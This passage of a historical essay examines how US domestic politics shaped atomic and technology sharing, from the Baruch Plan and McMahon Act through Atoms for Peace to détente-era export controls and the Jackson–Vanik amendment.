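By 23 October Byrnes had a better argument, that cooperation depended on free inspection. He said American representatives could barely move around in Soviet-occupied Romania and Bulgaria, and inspectors would have an even harder time in the Soviet Union. He had put this to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. According to State Department minutes of the meeting, Byrnes claimed that Oppenheimer finally admitted the situation was pretty bad.

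The British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, came to Washington in November 1945. On the 15th, they and Truman declared that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and called for a United Nations commission to work out controls. They were willing to exchange basic science but would withhold industrial details until enforceable safeguards existed. Nobody at the conference proposed approaching the Soviets directly, which Stimson had thought most important.

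Byrnes then decided to take the commission plan to Moscow himself. Shortly before leaving in December, he told members of the Senate's new atomic energy committee what he intended. They were alarmed that he might agree to exchange information before inspection was in place, and after he had gone they complained to Truman.

The Soviets accepted the commission almost without argument, asking only that it answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Opposition came from Washington. The communiqué listed four objectives for the commission, with the exchange of scientific information first and inspection last, and suspicious readers assumed they would be carried out in that order. Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to his wife that it was "one more American giveaway". Senior figures in the administration were also calling the Moscow agreement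 a Munich pact, according to *Second Thoughts*, a press report from Washington in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

Acheson and Truman met Vandenberg and settled the matter with a public statement, which Truman cleared in advance. Vandenberg announced that the four objectives belonged together, that full security would accompany each stage, and that Congress would have to approve the result. The *New York Times* took this as an informal promise to disclose nothing until a working inspection system existed. A few senators had thus obtained, without a vote, a public commitment that Truman would suffer politically for breaking.

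### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed Acheson to lead a committee on what the United States should propose to the new commission. Acheson recruited a panel of experts led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power project, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, finished on 17 March, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority run every dangerous activity, beginning with the uranium mines, to avoid relying on inspectors to catch governments cheating. The United States would eventually give up its atomic monopoly. Of the plans American officials drew up in these years, it came closest to pooling atomic technology.

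On the day Acheson delivered the report, Byrnes told him that Truman had asked Bernard Baruch to present it to the world. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had spent some of his Wall Street fortune on senators' campaigns. Byrnes and Truman expected his influence in the Senate to help pass the necessary legislation. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick".

Baruch refused to simply present a plan that others had written, and he made two changes to it. Any country that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent that punishment. He told Truman that punishment meant war. Acheson thought both changes were futile because no country would go to war with a great power over such a violation. He expected the changes to make the plan fail, but Truman backed Baruch.

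Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered by proposing to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and set up controls afterwards. Baruch showed little interest in bargaining and forced a vote at the end of the year. The commission approved his plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto later blocked it in the Security Council. Truman told Acheson that choosing Baruch was the worst mistake he had ever made.

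The appointment resembles the "ratification premium", the concessions that doves make to hawkish senators to get a treaty ratified, except that the administration made its concessions before it had a treaty and let its appointee decide what they would be. The resulting terms won goodwill in the Senate but made Soviet agreement less likely, so the administration never had a treaty to submit.

### How much domestic opposition decided

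Truman had reasons of his own for refusing to share. In a radio address on 9 August 1945, before anyone had protested against a giveaway, he called the bomb too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world and said that its makers would not reveal the secret until they had found a means of control. He ruled out sharing industrial knowledge at the cabinet meeting, a day before the leak. Byrnes had also rejected cooperation in August, telling one of Stimson's aides that he would negotiate better with the bomb in his hip pocket.

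Soviet conduct alone would probably have prevented an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin ordered his physicists to build a bomb as quickly as possible, and his government would not accept unrestricted inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that international control failed for several reasons, and that removing one of them would not have saved it. They point to conflicting interests around the world and to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945.

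Chace is more hopeful, arguing that Stalin's determination to have the bomb was a reaction to the American monopoly and that an early private approach might have changed his mind. Historians cannot tell from the record whether he is right, because the United States never made the offer Stimson wanted. In 1946 the Soviets rejected a different plan, which the United States presented publicly through the United Nations, using a negotiator who had little wish to compromise. Still, Stimson's proposal included no inspections, and it is hard to see how Truman could have verified a Soviet promise to stop work on the bomb.

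Domestic opposition affected the terms more than the basic decision. It probably made Acheson more cautious, it produced the promise that safeguards would come before information, and it was the reason for Baruch's appointment. Each of these made a deal harder to reach. A president who truly wanted Stimson's plan would have had advantages such as very high approval and the support of half his cabinet, but he would also have needed the Senate, where leading members of both parties objected to much more modest proposals.

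The backlash fell on Truman's subordinates. Byrnes came home from Moscow to accusations of appeasement. Wallace lost his job in September 1946, after a speech attacking the government's tough line on the Soviet Union. Truman had approved the speech because he liked one paragraph, and he complained afterwards that he had caught hell for it, according to an account held by the Truman Library. That same week, Wallace's department published a letter he had sent Truman in July, urging an atomic treaty even at the risk of being called an appeaser (Papers Past's *Wallace Again*). Wallace was dismissed over Soviet policy as a whole, of which the bomb was one part.

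### How a bill for openness became the McMahon Act

While diplomats argued about Moscow, Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy at home. The War Department helped write the first proposal, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, and the bill's House sponsor held only one day of hearings. Scientists who had worked on the bomb came to Washington to object, because the bill would let military officers run the new atomic agency and would punish researchers who shared information with up to five years in prison. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how women's groups, farmers and trade unions joined the campaign until Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

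Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a substitute bill on 20 December. It put five civilians in charge and, in its early form, reflected the scientists' wish for open research. Its secrecy section, titled "Dissemination of Information", offered the prospect of exchanging some scientific findings with other countries.

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed a spy network in Canada. Truman, Attlee and King already knew about it when they met in November, but the public found out in February 1946, in the middle of the debate over McMahon's bill. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal. May pleaded social responsibility. His defence, Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, sounded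 much like what respectable scientists were writing in favour of international control, and the case made all of them look unreliable.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was already attacking the bill for its weak security and for keeping the military away from the weapons (Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*). Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review the civilian commission's work and appeal to the president. Scientists protested again, and the senators settled for a Military Liaison Committee with a narrower role. The section on information was retitled "Control of Information".

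The senators already wanted secrecy before the spy case. Time's *The Congress* reported, after five months of committee work, that they had agreed to keep the secret and were arguing over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. But the case weakened those who wanted exceptions, and it broke while the bill could still be changed.

The final law created "restricted data", which covered information on making atomic weapons, producing the materials for them and using those materials for power. This information was secret from the moment it existed, whoever discovered it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Passing it on could carry the death penalty in the worst cases. The law also banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. Vandenberg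 had reached much the same understanding with Truman informally, but the law required a vote of both houses to lift the ban.

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946, and the House passed its version on 20 July by 265 to 79. Truman signed the Act on 1 August. The scientists won civilian control, but the evidence suggests they lost on secrecy. They had fought the prison terms in the May–Johnson bill, but the final Act made execution a possible penalty. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* counts the harsh penalties among late changes that thwarted them. The National WWII Museum instead counts the Act as a victory for the scientists and says they won looser rules on sharing knowledge.

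### Why the Act shut out Britain and Canada

Britain had started serious work on a bomb before the United States and had then moved its scientists into the American project. The Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943, set the terms. Neither country would use the bomb or pass information about it to third parties without the other's consent, and a joint committee that included Canada would manage the collaboration. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note promising full cooperation after the war, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government about it. After his death American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

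Congress knew about neither document. The Act made no distinction between allies and enemies, so from the American point of view it overrode all the wartime promises. Britain and Canada lost more from the backlash than the Soviet Union did, because only they had been exchanging atomic information with the United States.

McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. The remark was gracious, and part of it is plausible. The senators were ignorant, partly by design. Minutes at the Truman Library record general agreement at a cabinet meeting in late 1945, after senators had leaked an official's closed testimony, that congressional committees should not know everything about the bomb. Truman remarked that he didn't know how many bombs there were himself. If McMahon had seen the agreement in December, before the spy news, he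 might well have written in an exception for the wartime partners.

But the officials who did know about the agreement were already backing away from it. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and King had initialled a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". By the spring the Americans and British were disputing what the phrase meant. Attlee pressed Truman for help in building British plants, and Truman denied having promised any. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee had urged King to take a strong line and that King had declined. Neither house had voted yet, so the exchange was in trouble even without a law.

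The senators' reaction when they learned of the agreement is stronger evidence against McMahon's claim. In 1947 the administration told the new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Britain had a veto over using the bomb and was receiving half the uranium from the Congo, while American plants ran short. Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, the committee's Republican chairman, were appalled and wanted the British rights removed. If senators had seen the agreement in 1946, they might have passed a milder law, but they might also have objected to a secret treaty that no senator had approved.

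The British responded by building their own bomb. In January 1947 a small group of ministers, which excluded the main economic departments, secretly approved the programme. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, said that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and that the bomb had to have "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The Act therefore helped persuade a friendly country to become a nuclear power, at a cost it could hardly afford. But British ministers also wanted the bomb for status, and might have built one anyway.

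### The slow repair, 1948–1958

The first attempt to repair Anglo-American atomic cooperation, in January 1948, gave Britain little. Under the modus vivendi, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and let the United States have more of the uranium. In return it received technical information in limited areas. The administration argued that the McMahon Act allowed this exchange because it served the common defence. The arrangement soon ran into difficulty over plutonium, because the Pentagon did not think Britain was a safe place for atomic plants.

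In July 1949 Truman invited congressional leaders to Blair House to hear a broader plan for closer partnership with Britain, but met strong resistance. On 27 July Acheson, now Secretary of State, gave the Joint Committee an assurance about how the administration would proceed. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949), Senator Edwin Johnson, a Democrat, said he was greatly relieved, and the Republican William Knowland was gratified.

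Knowland also warned that members of Congress outside the committee might try to add a complete ban on atomic exchanges to the bill for military aid to allies, which the administration badly wanted. He thought the ban could be stopped if Truman said plainly that he could not act without formal approval from Congress. The Defense Secretary asked the committee not to push for a firmer promise than the one it had.

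Hickenlooper accepted the procedure but considered the plan illegal and unnecessary, and he found any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive". The Republican Eugene Millikin thought the United States had all the leverage and could get whatever it wanted from the British by being firm. Everyone in the room knew by then about Britain's part in the wartime project. Both men still objected, which is another reason to doubt that the same knowledge would have prevented the Act in 1946.

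On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In February 1950 Britain revealed that Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at its atomic research centre, had confessed to passing the Soviets material from his time at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb. His spying was one reason the Soviets had built a bomb so quickly. Much of the material had left the laboratory in 1945, before Congress passed the McMahon Act. In these years the Soviets gained a great deal of American atomic technology from spies rather than from Truman.

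The timing was terrible for the British, who had been pressing for complete collaboration. Acheson wrote that the talks stopped and did not resume while he was in office. Two more men then defected to the Soviet Union, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo in 1950 and Donald Maclean, the diplomat who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, in 1951. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) argues that the British tightened the vetting of their civil servants partly to convince the Americans that secrets would be safe in London.

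Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952. President Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act was unfair to allies. Congress amended it in 1954, mainly to allow wider peaceful use of atomic energy but also to allow some exchange of military information. Britain benefited little in practice, in part because Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to share than the president.

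The real change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower to ask whether they should now pool their efforts, and soon visited Washington. Congress amended the Act again in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange weapon designs. The amendment limited such exchanges to allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons on their own. Only Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, qualified.

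## Atoms for Peace, 1953–1957

In December 1953, eight years after Truman's cabinet argued over Stimson's plan, President Eisenhower publicly offered to pool nuclear fuel with the Soviet Union. Congress loosened the McMahon Act the next year to let American reactor technology go abroad. In 1957 the Senate approved U.S. membership in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included the Soviet Union. Eisenhower suffered no visible political damage from these moves.

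### From a warning to an offer

Eisenhower's speech making the offer began as a plan to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become. In January 1953 a panel of State Department consultants chaired by Oppenheimer called for more candour about nuclear weapons. According to the lecture *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), one of the panel's fears was that either side might start a preventive war to stop the other from building a stockpile large enough for a "knockout blow".

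Officials started work on a presidential address in April, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Chronology of the "Atoms for Peace" Project* (1954). By July they were calling the project Operation Candor, a name that appears in papers at the Eisenhower Library and, by September, in a *Washington Post* headline.

The offer of an international fuel pool came later. C. D. Jackson (1955), the White House adviser who worked on the drafts, told a journalist that Eisenhower had suggested it in an August memorandum to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Jackson had some reason to credit his former boss, but the date is plausible because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that month, which made a speech of only bad news harder to give.

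The speech was in its fifth draft by 28 November. Eisenhower then met the British and French leaders in Bermuda, where Churchill asked him to restore the wartime atomic partnership. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Eisenhower replied that American law limited what he could share. Within days, he offered to pool nuclear fuel with the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, told the United Nations on 8 December that he had first planned to say much of what was in the speech to the American people. He kept the warning that the Soviets also knew how to make atomic weapons and that no defence could guarantee a city's safety, and he said the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945. Only in the last third of the speech did he propose that the governments "principally involved" give a new international agency uranium and fissile material, which can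 sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity.

Eisenhower also promised to submit any such plan to Congress. The public learned of his plan in his own words, whereas it had first heard of Stimson's through a garbled leak.

### Five ways of presenting the plan

Peaceful use was the most prominent theme. Eisenhower told reporters that people who heard the word "atomic" thought only of destruction and of two nations, and that he wanted them to see a way to improve everyone's life. This emphasis drew attention away from the rival and towards countries that lacked electricity. Government exhibits on peaceful uses of atomic energy opened in São Paulo and Berlin in 1954, and another toured 18 Italian cities.

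American leadership became a more useful argument for ratification once other governments had backed the U.S. proposal. By the time the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency reached the Senate, the United States and 79 other nations had signed it. In *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute*, Eisenhower (1957) urged senators to make the United States, which had proposed the agency, one of the first countries to ratify the statute. A senator who voted no would be rejecting an American idea that most of the world had accepted.

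The commercial argument had a ready audience in industry. The *Official History of the USAEC* describes equipment manufacturers and electric utilities demanding a larger role in atomic energy in the autumn of 1952, before Eisenhower took office. Foreign reactor programmes would give these firms customers. Eisenhower did not mention American sales at the United Nations, where doing so would have weakened his speech.

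In private, Eisenhower's staff talked more about propaganda. In late December, Jackson told him that the Soviets had answered much as Washington expected, by burying the fuel pool in general disarmament proposals (*The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*). He thought their only alternative was to admit they were "hopelessly trapped". He wanted a reactor in Berlin, partly paid for with private American money, and public pledges of support from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. If Moscow refused the offer, it would look hostile, and an American who attacked the plan risked helping Moscow win the argument.

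The fifth argument was that a pool would shrink the Soviet stockpile. David Fischer, a historian of the agency, says its main purpose was to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither country had enough for a surprise knockout blow (Fischer, in *Looking back*). Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States has 1,000 units of bomb material, the Soviet Union has 300, and a knockout blow needs 250. If each contributes 100, the Soviets have 200 left, too little for such a blow, while the Americans still have 900.

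The example also shows two problems. The United States would have to contribute more than 750 units to fall below 250, so equal contributions would disarm only the Soviets, as Moscow could work out. And if the Soviets made another 100 units a year, they would be back at 300 within twelve months.

Eisenhower's officials knew about the second difficulty. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, noted in a memorandum that governments could set up a pool without stopping or inspecting production, and that the pool might hold only a very small part of their stocks. Eisenhower presented this as an advantage in his speech, because a small pool could start without the suspicion that worldwide inspection would cause.

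Bowie thought the speech also committed the United States to discussing atomic disarmament separately from conventional weapons. Frank Nash of the Defense Department replied that this would be "defense suicide", since the Soviets had larger conventional forces. Jackson calmed the quarrel by saying that Eisenhower had never meant to interfere with the planned build-up of American atomic weapons, so the military could accept the plan. By 1957, Fischer writes, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for the agency looked likely to be carried out soon.

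### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Eisenhower needed a new law before he could share much, because Congress had never lifted the 1946 ban on exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy. The 1954 Act replaced the ban with agreements for particular countries. The government could now supply a partner with reactor fuel and restricted data on building and running reactors, if the partner guaranteed not to use them for weapons or any other military purpose. A separate section allowed an arrangement with a group of nations, such as the proposed pool. These civilian agreements could not include information on designing or making weapons.

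The Joint Committee had 30 days to review each nuclear cooperation agreement before it took effect, an early form of the review Congress applies to such agreements today. The committee had nine members from each house, wrote most atomic legislation, and had a legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing. Its members could object to a deal in private before it became a scandal. They also shared responsibility for the policy, which made it awkward for them to denounce it later. Sterling Cole, the Republican congressman who chaired the committee in 1954 and sponsored that year's Atomic Energy Act, became the first director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

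The bill met resistance in Congress mainly over domestic issues rather than the sharing of technology with foreigners. Senators fought over whether private companies or public bodies should produce atomic power, and whether firms should have to share their patents. On 13 August 1954 the Senate voted 48 to 41 to reject the version that negotiators from the two houses had agreed on. Voteview's *Key Vote 83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242* (1954) classifies the vote under government management and special-interest regulation. Congress passed a revised version within days, and Eisenhower signed it on 30 August.

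### The Senate and the atomic agency

American and Soviet diplomats discussed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) between themselves before wider negotiations began (State Department, *History of IAEA Negotiations*). Representatives of 12 nations, including the Soviet Union, drafted the statute in Washington in 1956. All 82 states at a conference in New York that autumn supported the final text, which Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, called a remarkable result for a subject so close to national security.

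The Senate was less enthusiastic. On 2 May 1957 Eisenhower and his advisers met to discuss resistance there. Goodpaster (1957), in *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, recorded the objections and Strauss's answers, to which Eisenhower added the point that China would have to accept inspection:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| The treaty is a giveaway | It is not |
| More countries will be able to build atomic weapons | They will anyway, and the treaty allows inspection |
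| Communist China could join | The United States could leave, and China would have to accept inspection |
| Agreements with single countries are enough | They do not cover every friendly country, and many countries face no inspection |
| Soviet satellite states could get American fuel | The United States can direct its fuel to countries with which it has treaties |
| Members could later change the statute to America's disadvantage | A change needs a two-thirds vote and would bind the United States only if it ratified it |

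Critics worried about who else might benefit, since Moscow already had the bomb, and none of the six objections was to working with the Soviet Union itself. The answer about satellite states also shows how far the plan had moved from a true pool, since Washington could decide where its own fuel went.

Eisenhower arranged to see William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Bourke Hickenlooper the next morning. Both had been at the tense 1949 meeting about sharing with Britain. They talked with the president for 40 minutes, but no record of the conversation has turned up. The most prominent opponent was another Republican, John Bricker of Ohio, who had spent years trying to limit the president's treaty powers.

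Eisenhower's written message to the Senate dealt with much the same worries. He promised that the United States would supply fuel only as the inspection system took effect, and said that the country had no obligation to disclose secrets. He said the formula for choosing the agency's governing board would protect American interests. He also gave "reasonable assurance" that countries outside the United Nations, which at the time meant Communist China above all, would stay out of the agency.

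The Foreign Relations Committee held four days of hearings in May together with the senators on the Joint Committee. It approved the statute with one condition. The State Department protested the condition, which required the United States to withdraw if the agency adopted an amendment that the Senate disapproved of (Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory*). Strauss had already offered the freedom to leave as a reassurance, and the committee made leaving mandatory in such a case. The condition did Eisenhower little harm unless the members changed the statute, but it gave senators a say over the agency's future.

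The full Senate approved the statute on 18 June 1957, as ProQuest's *Eighty-Fifth Congress* notes. A treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 64 if all 96 voted. Only 47 senators were Republicans, so Eisenhower needed Democratic votes. He signed the ratification on 29 July, and in August Congress passed a separate law on American participation.

### Why Congress agreed

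Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe, so few people could plausibly call him naive about security. This gave him the hawk's advantage that later experiments found. Hickenlooper's change of attitude fits this explanation. In 1949, under Truman, he found proposals to share atomic secrets with Britain offensive, but by December 1953 Jackson was suggesting him as a public advocate of the fuel plan. Hickenlooper may also have changed because the president was now from his own party, or because the Soviets had the bomb.

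Eisenhower's military standing was not enough by itself to overcome domestic opposition to sharing nuclear technology. It helped him share civilian technology with many countries, but it helped much less when he wanted to share weapons knowledge with Britain, a close ally that had to wait until after Sputnik. The comparison is imperfect because Fuchs's spying and Strauss's own reluctance also held back the exchange with Britain. It still suggests that withholding weapons knowledge did more to limit opposition to Atoms for Peace than Eisenhower's reputation did.

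The effect of the framing is harder to judge. After three years of publicity, senators still called the treaty a giveaway, and most of Strauss's answers concerned inspection, control over fuel and the right to leave. Senators apparently wanted to know what the United States could refuse to do. Publicity may have mattered more by building support, since manufacturers wanted customers and foreign governments wanted reactors. Without the prospect of sales and reactors, a safe agreement would have had few defenders.

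The Soviet Union also gained little that it lacked, since it already had its own weapons and reactors. It received a seat in the agency and access to what other countries published. The largest exchange was a technical conference in Geneva in August 1955, which the United States proposed and supplied with a great deal of information. Most American help went to countries that were not rivals, so the episode shows less about what Congress would accept in a joint project with an adversary.

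### India's test and the argument over proliferation

Critics later argued that the programme had helped countries develop nuclear weapons, citing India as their main example. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. American institutions also trained Indian nuclear scientists. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and on 18 May 1974 set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

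The test exposed a weakness in the distinction between civilian and military nuclear technology, which had helped the policy through Congress. Washington had withheld weapon designs, but the hardest part of building a bomb is usually making the plutonium or enriched uranium, and a civilian reactor can produce plutonium. Engineers who learn to run reactors and handle spent fuel also gain some of the skills that a weapons programme needs.

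Defenders reply that the knowledge was spreading anyway. Britain, France and the Soviet Union could all sell reactors, perhaps on looser terms, and American help gave Washington a chance to demand inspections. The agency that Eisenhower proposed later became the inspector for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India had not signed that treaty, and its supply agreements predated the agency, so international inspectors had no access to the reactor. Defenders therefore see India's test as an argument for stricter inspection.

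Inspectors could have made the diversion harder to hide, but they would not have removed the skills that India had gained. It is also unclear how much the American contribution mattered, because India had able physicists and a Canadian reactor, and might have found heavy water elsewhere. The programme probably saved India time, but it is harder to establish how many other countries it slowed down by bringing them under inspection.

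The political reaction came long after the decision. A Senate subcommittee held 12 days of hearings on proliferation in 1975 and 1976, which the Foreign Relations Committee published as *Nonproliferation Issues* (1977). Congress tightened the rules for nuclear exports in 1978. Eisenhower had died in 1969, and his successors had to deal with the suppliers, the new restrictions and India.

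## Technology sales to the Soviet Union during détente

In the 1970s, American companies sold advanced machinery directly to the Soviet Union. Presidents Nixon and Ford encouraged the sales, as did Henry Kissinger, who shaped foreign policy under both. The sales were part of détente, a policy of easing tension with Moscow through summits, arms control and trade. Several of the sales later became scandals, and Congress put new limits on trade, credit and export licences.

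### Trade as a way to moderate Moscow

Congress favored more trade with the Soviet Union before Nixon did. In 1969 it replaced a 1949 export law, which had aimed at a near-total embargo, because West European and Japanese firms were winning orders that American firms had to refuse. The administration would have accepted minor changes to the old law.

Nixon at first made trade conditional on Soviet concessions. He rejected the sale of 311 gear-cutting machines to Soviet vehicle plants three times before approving it in May 1971. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) summarizes licensing files that show officials trying to trade the machines for political concessions. The State Department suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking Moscow to help American prisoners in North Vietnam, while the Defense Secretary wanted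 a specific concession first. Moscow publicly rejected any such bargain, and the files give no reason for Nixon's eventual approval.

The Nixon administration became more generous with technology sales after the Moscow summit of May 1972. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the theory behind détente. Trade would make the Soviet and Western economies interdependent, which would give Soviet leaders more to lose from a quarrel and expose Soviet consumers to more Western goods and ideas. Sceptics wanted to sell technology only in exchange for changes in Soviet policy. The two approaches were hard to combine, because a threat to cut off trade has little force until the other side depends on that trade, and by then, if the theory is right, the threat may be unnecessary.

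Credit mattered as much as licences, because the Soviets were short of Western currency. The Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances American exports, made its first loan to the Soviet Union in February 1973. Within 15 months it had more than $460 million at stake there, supporting over $1 billion in exports. It charged 6% while commercial rates were rising, so critics could describe the loans as a subsidy to an adversary.

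### The Bryant grinding machines

The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont made machines that ground miniature ball bearings to very fine tolerances. Missile guidance systems and civilian instruments both use such bearings. In 1972 Bryant applied to sell the Soviets 164 machines. The Kennedy administration had revoked licences for a similar sale in 1961, after objections in the Senate.

Shortly before Nixon left for Moscow, the interagency licensing committee unanimously recommended against selling the American grinders to the Soviet Union. Officials reopened the case after he returned. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them equally good. The Pentagon dropped its objection, and the committee reversed its recommendation after four months, without much discussion.

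GAO found two weaknesses in the decision. Under Nixon's policy, foreign competition did not justify approving an export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware, and the reviewers expected these machines to ease a military shortage of precision bearings. The Pentagon also withdrew its objection without considering whether the Swiss might agree not to sell. Switzerland did not belong to CoCom, the committee in which the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on trade with communist countries, and Washington had already failed to get such machines controlled through it.

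The sale of American bearing grinders became notorious later in the decade, when the Soviets deployed accurate missiles with several warheads each. Critics said the grinders had made the guidance systems possible. The timing makes this doubtful, because the Soviets were already flight-testing multiple-warhead missiles in 1973. Their engineers had probably designed the guidance before machines licensed in 1972 could have supplied many bearings. Accuracy also depends on accelerometers, computers and years of testing. The machines more likely helped the Soviets make good bearings in quantity, which would still have been a military benefit.

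Nixon suffered no visible political damage from the sale. He had a hawkish reputation, which protected leaders from backlash in later experiments, and he had already resigned over Watergate by the time the criticism peaked.

### What Congress did in 1974

The most important restriction concerned emigration rather than technology. In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants, many of them Jews, a heavy tax for their schooling. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted détente, proposed making trade benefits depend on free emigration, and Charles Vanik, a Democrat from Ohio, sponsored the measure in the House. Their supporters included Jewish organizations, trade unions, human rights advocates and anti-communists. The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment to the Trade Act by 88 to 0 in December 1974.

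The Jackson–Vanik amendment withheld trade benefits from communist countries that denied their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving. These countries could not receive government credits, sign a commercial agreement with the United States, or gain most-favoured-nation status, which gives a country's goods the same low tariffs as other trading partners' goods. The president could waive the ban after reporting to Congress that a waiver would promote free emigration and that the country had given assurances about its future conduct. Either house could veto the benefits within 90 days. Romania and Hungary obtained waivers by giving assurances in private talks, and Hungary also put its assurances in writing.

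Senator Adlai Stevenson III, a Democrat, sponsored a $300 million cap on new Export-Import Bank loans and guarantees for the Soviet Union. At most $40 million could go to energy exploration, and none could go to energy production. The president could raise the cap only if Congress approved. Stevenson doubted that the United States could "buy detente with credits", and he worried that loans for factories would free Soviet resources for the military. The Jackson–Vanik amendment soon ended the credits, which made the cap irrelevant.

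Congress also gave the Pentagon a formal role in licensing that year. The Defense Secretary was to review exports to communist countries and could advise the president to refuse any that would significantly increase their military capability. If the president rejected the advice, Congress had 30 days to block the export by majority vote. By 1979, according to OTA, no administration had granted a licence over a Defense Secretary's objection.

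The Pentagon was weaker than that record suggests, because its officials often gave way before a dispute reached the president. In 1978 they opposed three export licences for a company's metal-coating process, because the Air Force used the company's products in its jet engines. The Commerce Department had already told the company to expect approval for two of the three, and it asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The Pentagon conceded those two, and then the third after meeting the company. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the government revoked all three licences, although it had essentially the same information as when it approved them. By then the company had handed over all the technical data.

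### Moscow's reply and the effect on emigration

The Soviets had stopped collecting the education tax in 1973, and in 1974 they gave Kissinger private assurances about emigration. That October, Jackson announced at the White House that he expected at least 60,000 exit permits a year. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko wrote to Kissinger denying that Moscow had promised any number, and Moscow published the letter in December. In January 1975 it refused to bring the 1972 trade agreement with the United States into force.

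Jewish emigration was already falling when the amendment passed:

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1971 | over 14,000 |
| 1972 | 31,500 |
| 1973 | almost 35,000 |
| 1974 | 20,700 |
| 1975 | 13,300 |
| 1976 | 14,300 |
| 1977 | 16,700 |
| 1978 | nearly 30,000 |
| 1979 | 50,000 (projected) |

These figures may reflect Moscow adjusting Jewish emigration to suit its diplomacy, an explanation OTA sets out at length. On this reading, Moscow let people leave in the hope of preventing the amendment, cut the numbers when Congress defied it, and raised them again to help the SALT II arms control treaty through the Senate. Another possibility is that the numbers followed the wishes of Soviet Jews, some of whom had doubts about moving to Israel after the 1973 war. Informal surveys suggested that Moscow refused fewer than 5% of applications. OTA could not tell which explanation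 was right because the Soviets kept the number of applicants secret.

Later events favour the first reading. Emigration fell below 1,000 in 1984, when relations were at their worst, and it is hard to believe that so few people wanted to leave. But the amendment was in force in both the best and worst years, which suggests that Moscow was responding to relations with Washington in general rather than to the amendment itself.

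The economic damage fell largely on American exporters. Tariffs made little difference to Soviet sales, but all the Soviet orders for complete American factories came in the short period when Export-Import Bank credit was available. In 1977 West Germany and France provided about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, Japan nearly $5 billion, and the United States $945 million. Some American multinationals supplied their technology through subsidiaries in countries that offered better credit. The Soviets still got the technology, while the equipment orders went to America's allies.

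### The Bucy report and the Cyber 76

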